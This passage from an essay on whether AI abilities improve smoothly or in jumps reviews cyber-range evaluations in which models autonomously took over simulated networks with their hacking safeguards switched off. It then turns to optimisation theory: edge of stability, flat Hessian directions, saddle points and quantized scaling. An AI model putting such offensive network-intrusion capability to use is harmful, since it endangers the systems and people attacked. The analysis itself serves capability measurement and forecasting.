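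Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits, but could not tell how much better it was at finding flaws. In April, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level, and in May they were 262% above. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models to help organisations secure their software, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

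### The UK's hardest test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over from start to finish. Its April range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

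AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 runs, while GPT-6 Astra finished 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth.

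The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. Completing the range is also a threshold metric, so a model gets no credit for finishing most of it.

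The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, whereas the gun in AI Impacts' argument was expensive. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and an attacker who could use it without safeguards would not need to pay for the training. Competition to build useful AI may therefore do little to smooth the growth of a harmful ability that arises as a by-product. But Anthropic's statement about training does not cover OpenAI's models, so the Zero Energy result is weaker evidence about by-products than the Mythos Preview results.

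### Telling ability from score

Partial scores from the same runs are the best check on a threshold metric. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, but its partial scores show a solid, much less dramatic improvement. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The difference roughly matches the exact-match arithmetic. If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, a model that succeeds at each step with probability $p$ finishes all 32 steps with probability $p^{32}$ and completes $p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32}$ steps on average.

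| Success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 95.3% | 16 | 21% |
| 97.6% | 22 | 46% |

Halving the failure rate at each step explains the change in average steps and roughly doubles the chance of finishing. A model with a 21% chance of finishing would fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time, so Opus 4.6 may have been slightly unlucky. Real steps differ in difficulty, and models can get stuck on particular ones, but we don't need to assume that a new ability appeared between these two models.

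Zero Energy is harder to explain away. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed 12 times, its true success rate was probably below 22%. Under the same assumptions, moving from 22% to 76% requires the failure rate at each step to fall by a factor of more than five, which would be a large improvement between two models even on a smooth scale. A smaller improvement might be enough if the whole range depended on one difficult discovery, because progress on that one skill could turn nearly every failure into a success. Records of how far Sol got in its failed attempts would help show whether it did.

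Tests with tasks of varying difficulty also show whether an improvement is broad. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on its own challenges:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

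Scores at least doubled wherever either model had any success, so hacking ability seems to have risen sharply between these two models. The all-or-nothing score on Zero Energy made the rise look even bigger. The elite challenges show that a model can score perfectly on one range without having reached the limit of the skill.

Old test questions can overstate a model's ability. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The lower score is a better guide to how it handles new flaws, but measuring the jump would require running the earlier model on the rebuilt test too. A test can also hide a jump when both models score close to the maximum. Epoch AI found that several early comparisons understated Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 for this reason.

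The models should also have the same token limit. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A newer model given more tokens could therefore appear to leap ahead of an older one that would do just as well with the same number. Testing versions between public releases would also help, because outsiders who see only released models see larger steps than the developer does. Epoch AI reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the April version was much stronger.

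A threshold can matter even if every component skill improves smoothly. A plane that runs out of fuel 1,500 miles from Newfoundland has not crossed the Atlantic, and an attacker who completes most of the steps may still not control the network. In both cases, a partial score explains why success came suddenly, but success still gave people an ability they did not have before.

Partial scores are most useful as a warning of a jump. Grace makes this point about intercontinental missiles, which fly unpowered for most of the way and so must be very fast to travel far. Anyone following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted that the Atlantic record for delivering weapons would leap once a rocket could cross. The nearest equivalent for hacking is counting the steps completed on cyber ranges that AI models have not yet finished, but this is less reliable because nobody knows how hard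 the remaining steps are. AISI had published such counts in April and still expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

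## How optimisers move through real loss landscapes

Researchers often study a case because it contained a jump, so a collection of cases cannot settle tristanm's question of whether real loss landscapes make jumps likely. Researchers can measure the slope and curvature of a landscape along the path that training takes, even when the landscape has billions of dimensions and cannot be drawn.

### Whether steepest descent finds the cliffs

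In *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, tristanm argues that steepest descent follows the direction of greatest change, so it should go over cliffs more often than random motion does. On this view, the loss being optimised should jump most, whereas Christiano expects the opposite.

The argument is right about random motion. A short step of length $s$ in the steepest direction lowers a loss $g$ by about $s|\nabla g|$. A step of the same length in a random direction typically changes $g$ by only $s|\nabla g|/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of parameters, and is as likely to raise $g$ as to lower it. With ten billion parameters, the change from a random step is typically 100,000 times smaller.

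But Christiano compares against training on a different loss, and that training isn't random. The next table uses the chain-rule relation with a cosine of 0.5 between the gradients of the optimised loss $f$ and the second loss $g$.

| Slope of $f$ | Slope of $g$ | Fall in $f$ when training on $f$ | Fall in $g$ when training on $f$ | Fall in $g$ when training on $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
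| 2 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three falls are per unit of training time. When the slopes are similar, the optimised loss changes most, as tristanm expects. When $g$ is ten times as steep as $f$, training on $f$ makes $g$ fall five times as fast as $f$. Training on $g$ directly would make it fall another twenty times faster, which also supports tristanm's view. In the last row, $g$ is nearly flat, and training on $f$ improves it faster than direct training would. This is how training on single tokens gets a model off the plateau in exact match.

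These speeds apply at a single point, but a jump depends on how the speed changes along a path. The two kinds of training also take different paths. tristanm notes that direct optimisation could get stuck at a saddle point or in a local minimum, while a different objective, or even random motion, could push the system out.

### How step size limits curvature

The table assumes infinitely small steps. Real steps have a definite size, which limits how sharply the optimised loss can curve. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as the parameters move in some direction. In a valley $\frac{1}{2}Sx^2$ with curvature $S$, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

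$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta S)\,x_t$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, the limit $2/\eta$ is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies $x$ by −0.9, so $x$ changes sign every step but shrinks towards zero. At 210 the multiplier is −1.1, and the swings grow by 10% per step.

Training can continue with the curvature hovering around the limit, which researchers call the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes this in a small image-recognition transformer trained with a step size of 0.01, for which the limit is 200. The largest curvature rose to 200 by about step 2,900. The system then swung across the valley more and more widely, and the loss went up. Before training could fail, the curvature dropped back below 200 and the swings shrank. This cycle repeated while the loss fell over the long run.

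The swings bring the curvature down. Suppose the valley's curvature depends on a second parameter $y$, so the loss is $\frac{1}{2}S(y)x^2$. Its slope in $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}S'(y)x^2$, which has the same sign on both sides of the valley because $x$ is squared. Every swing therefore pushes $y$ towards a flatter part of the valley, and wider swings push harder. It is less clear why the curvature keeps rising in the first place. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are proofs for deep linear networks but no quantitative explanation for realistic ones.

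Cohen and colleagues average out the swings to get a smooth path, which they call the central flow. The recorded loss is the loss along this path, which falls smoothly, plus a contribution from the swings. This supports statement 1, that the optimised loss changes continuously, once short-lived bumps are averaged away. Their derivation was informal, but it predicted the averaged loss accurately for several kinds of network. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) later derived the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent. It also explains that shrinking the step size to zero is the wrong limit, because the curvature then never reaches $2/\eta$. *Edge Flow* (2026) models the swings as well as the average, and reproduces the spikes in the loss.

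The swings also affect a second loss. If its curvature in the swinging direction is $c$, a swing of size $x$ adds about $\frac{1}{2}cx^2$ to it on average. This loss can therefore spike and recover without any lasting change in the model.

Most of this work used the whole dataset at every step, which developers of language models do not do. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in language models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At more than 3,000 points in over 100 training runs, they replaced the real loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated training with various step sizes. In one example, the simulation was stable at the step size in use but diverged at 1.2 times that size. Many of the other points were similarly close to the limit. Training was no longer at the edge when batches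 were small or when the step size had fallen far enough late in training.

Halving the step size doubles the curvature that training can tolerate, which probably explains why fine-tuning suddenly began to harm SmolLM3 more. Away from the edge of stability, the details of the optimiser may matter less. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained one network with a broad family of optimisers and found that changing the optimiser made a difference only at or near the edge. It tested a single problem, so others may behave differently.

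At the edge, step size can also affect which examples a network learns first. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 images. When it reached the edge, they made two copies and halved the step size for one, which took it off the edge. After the same amount of training (steps multiplied by step size), the copy still at the edge had learned unusual and mislabelled images better, and typical and borderline images worse.

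The unusual images benefited because their gradients pointed along the direction of greatest curvature. The researchers had made these images by shifting ordinary ones in a shared direction, and the advantage largely vanished when they instead shifted each image the same distance in a random direction. The effect also weakened as the number of classes grew. A developer can therefore change some second losses through the step size alone, though the two copies drifted apart gradually and neither jumped.

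The limit of $2/\eta$ on curvature applies only to the optimised loss. A second loss can have far greater curvature at the same parameters, because training never has to settle in its valleys. The edge of stability therefore does little to smooth out cliffs in the second loss.

### Flat directions

A network has as many curvature values as parameters. They are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, a table of all the second derivatives of the loss. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes the usual pattern in trained networks, in which a large group of values lies near zero and a few are much larger. Arjevani attributes this pattern to a hidden symmetry. The real network differs only slightly from a highly symmetric one, whose symmetry would force many of its curvature values to be exactly zero.

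Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, studied a network with about 118,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. Of its 50 largest curvature values, all but nine stayed close to zero. They also found nearly flat paths between separately trained networks, along which the error varied by only about a hundredth of its maximum.

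Moving a distance $d$ from a minimum, in a direction with curvature $\kappa$, raises the optimised loss by $\frac{1}{2}\kappa d^2$. If $\kappa$ is 0.0001 and $d$ is 1, the loss rises by only 0.00005. A second loss may be steep in that direction, so it could change a great deal without any visible change in the training curve.

Flat directions leave room for such a change, but something still has to push the system along them. The gradient mostly does not, because it tends to lie along the few directions with large curvature, according to research summarised in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026). If a network's largest curvature is at the limit of $2/\eta$, each step in a direction with a ten-thousandth of that curvature covers 0.02% of the remaining distance to the minimum in that direction. Covering half the distance takes about 3,500 steps.

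In grokking, weight decay moved the weights. At the edge of stability, the swings move them towards flatter regions. In fine-tuning, the new data can create a slope in a direction that was flat for the old data. Weight decay usually moves the weights slowly, so a second loss would jump only if it were steep somewhere along the path. Fine-tuning can move them faster, because the new loss may be steep from the first step.

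There is less evidence for very large models. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the curvature of the loss of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model on Wikipedia text and found some large negative values. A negative value means the loss surface bends downwards in that direction, so the model was not at a minimum for this text. That is unsurprising if the loss on this text is a second loss for the model. But Granziol and Juarev don't know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data, so they call the result only indicative.

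Their measurements of two smaller models, both on text like the models' training data, hint that bigger models have smoother landscapes. The researchers averaged curvature over a short distance and varied that distance. Over the same range of distances, the results stayed fairly consistent for a model with 1.4 billion parameters but changed somewhat for one with 160 million. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

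### Unrelated losses in ten billion dimensions

With so many flat directions, hidden changes might seem almost inevitable, but the geometry of high dimensions works against them. Take two random directions among $n$ parameters and turn the axes so that the first direction lies along one of them. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is then a single coordinate of the second. The squares of its $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size

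$$|\cos\varphi| \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For ten billion parameters this is $10^{-5}$. A second loss that was equally steep but unrelated to the optimised loss would change only about 1/100,000 as fast, and would be as likely to get worse as to improve. To change as fast as the optimised loss, it would have to be 100,000 times as steep. Training is therefore very unlikely to make an unrelated loss jump by chance.

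However, the losses people care about are seldom unrelated. Chen and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.037 between the gradient for pretraining text and the gradient for school maths answers in a model with 3 billion parameters. That is about 2,000 times what two random directions would give.

Gradients can overlap this much if they mostly lie in the same small set of directions. Two random vectors in the same 100-dimensional subspace have a typical cosine of 0.1, however many parameters the network has. If training concentrates in a few steep directions and two tasks use the same parts of the network, the overlap depends more on the number of shared directions than on the number of parameters.

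So a second loss usually changes little unless it shares structure with the optimised loss. If the sharing is very consistent, the second loss follows the optimised one smoothly, as the losses on broad collections of text do. A jump is more likely when the overlap changes during training, as it did for the last part of the ten-part toy network.

Randomness in high dimensions can also delay the appearance of something the network has been learning all along. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, analyse a linear network whose weights start as random noise and move steadily towards a simple target pattern. At first, the noise hides the pattern in the network's weight matrix. At a critical time, a direction aligned with the pattern separates from the noise. Their condition for this can be solved for the critical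 number of steps:

$$t_c = \frac{\ln\left(1+\sigma r^{1/4}\right)}{-\ln(1-\eta)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scale of the initial noise and $r$ is the matrix's height divided by its width. For a square matrix with $\sigma = 1$ and a step size of 0.01, the separation happens at about step 69. The distance to the target falls by 1% at every step, so it has halved by then. The optimised loss falls smoothly throughout, while an observer looking for the pattern in the matrix finds nothing until about step 69. Simulations with nonlinear networks and real data showed similar behaviour, but the exact formula applies only to the linear model.

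### From one saddle point to the next

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies networks that start with very small weights. Such networks often pass near a series of saddle points and become more complex each time they leave one. The loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

Near each saddle, some neurons have almost no weight on their inputs or outputs and hardly affect the network's output. Kumar and Haupt prove that these small weights stay small for a long time but turn towards particular directions. In their experiments, the network then left the saddle, began using a new group of neurons and approached another saddle. Much of the preparation for a drop in the loss therefore happens while the loss is level.

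Researchers have proved the whole sequence only for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular kinds of data. Kumar and Haupt describe the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

Rawal and DeWeese prove how long a deep nonlinear network takes to escape the first saddle. This time depends on the number of layers that start small and on the strength of the simple correlation between inputs and answers, $\Gamma = \lVert\mathbb{E}[yx]\rVert$. Doubling $\Gamma$ halves the time. Contributions to $\Gamma$ from different features of the target can cancel. If two features contribute 1 and −0.9 in the same direction, $\Gamma$ is 0.1, and the escape takes ten times as long as with the first feature alone.

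The theory requires $\Gamma$ to be positive, which excludes some of the hardest tasks. In the linear-map task that Baherwani and colleagues gave to transformers, no single input bit is correlated with the answer, so $\Gamma$ is zero. The theory also assumes infinitely small steps and a squared-error loss, and it covers only the first escape.

Measuring curvature would not always reveal that the optimiser will escape a saddle. Rawal and DeWeese point out that when several layers start with small weights, the first saddle may have no negative curvature. The downhill direction can then be detected only from derivatives higher than the second, so a developer who checked the Hessian could mistake the saddle for a minimum.

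The evidence for larger models is partial. Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout language-model pretraining, meaning that the loss always curved downwards in some direction. After the first phase of training, this negative curvature was less than a tenth the size of the largest positive curvature. If the same ratio held for plain gradient descent at the edge of stability, movement in a downward-curving direction could grow by up to 20% per step, or tenfold in about 13 steps. Training could therefore escape a saddle very quickly compared with a run of many thousands of steps. But negative curvature alone does not show that training lingers at saddles, because it could equally be present while many skills improve at once.

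Starting with larger weights or scaling up a network's output can remove the plateaus. Training is then close to linear in the parameters, a "lazy" regime that some researchers think causes the delay in grokking. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is also nearly linear. If so, saddle points would explain little about sudden changes in fine-tuning, and a steep second loss would be a more likely cause.

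Ersoy and colleagues found jumps by varying the weight penalty instead of watching a single run. They increased the penalty in small steps and retrained the digit network each time. At five large transitions, the network abruptly lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three networks with different starting points gave indistinguishable curves, and a step size ten times as large produced the same transitions. This is good evidence that the jumps come from the landscape rather than from chance or the optimiser. The penalised loss also jumped, as it did in the toy example where a local optimiser switched valleys late.

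### Measuring the flatness of a solution

Curvature is a poor guide when a surface is flat in complicated ways. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, instead measures how much room there is around a solution. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Ignoring logarithmic factors, for small $\epsilon$

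$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For the bowl $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ it is 1, so halving $\epsilon$ halves the area. For $w_1^2w_2^2$, which is zero along both axes, it is ½, and halving $\epsilon$ removes only about 30% of the area. A low value means that many settings do the job almost equally well, so the coefficient serves as a measure of how simple a solution is.

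The theory predicts stages in learning. A Bayesian learner, which weighs every parameter setting by how well it explains the data, approximately prefers the solution with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda\ln n$$

where $n$ is now the number of examples and $L$ the average loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 40. The learner prefers the simple solution up to about 31,000 examples and the complex one after that. The quantity it minimises changes continuously, but a second loss can jump at the switch.

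In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient repeatedly while training a small language model, and divided training into stages at the points where it levelled off or turned. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and finally formed the two kinds of attention head that make up an induction circuit. The coefficient can mark changes inside a model, but the researchers placed these boundaries after seeing the curve. The formula may also be unreliable for gradient descent, which follows a single path and can stay with an old solution long after a better one exists.

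### Why totals look smooth while parts jump

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, or quanta, and that the network either has or lacks each one. If the network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and their frequency of use follows a power law, many small jumps add up to a smooth fall in the total loss.

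Let the $k$-th piece appear with frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. After the network has learned $n$ pieces, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If every piece needs the same number of parameters, a network with $N$ parameters holds a number of pieces proportional to $N$. If every piece also needs the same number of examples, a dataset of size $D$ teaches a number proportional to $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. The remaining loss is therefore

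$$L \propto N^{-\alpha} \quad\text{or}\quad L \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

depending on whether parameters or data are in short supply. With $\alpha = 1$, ten times as many parameters remove 90% of the remaining loss, and ten times as much data removes 68%.

These results depend on strong assumptions. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) lists them: the pieces are independent, each takes up the same fixed capacity, and the network learns them in order of frequency. It reports that positions in the board games Connect Four and Pentago do follow a power law in frequency. But some skills are probably much harder than others that are equally common, and networks trained on the same data can learn skills at very different times.

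Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets. For language models, they used gradients to group predictions that seemed to rely on the same skill. The groups' frequencies roughly followed a power law that matched how the models' loss falls with size, though they call this result tentative. The smooth curve is weak evidence for discrete skills because other theories also predict power laws, for example from the number of dimensions in which the data vary. Simon and colleagues report that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic models from the data and architecture.

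Later solvable models, such as the two-layer network that Ren and colleagues analysed, derive the order of learning from gradient descent instead of assuming it. But Ren and colleagues' proof still treats the components as orthogonal, so progress on one doesn't directly help with another. The drops may also coincide. When all the features leave a saddle together, as in the networks that Rawal and DeWeese studied, the total loss falls sharply too.

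The assumption of independence matters most for sudden changes in broad ability. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and a network has learned 100 pieces. If pieces 101 to 1,000 all depended on the same missing component, learning that component could remove 90% of the remaining loss at once, instead of 1% or less at a time. Induction heads are the nearest known equivalent in language models, and their formation caused only a small bump in the total loss.
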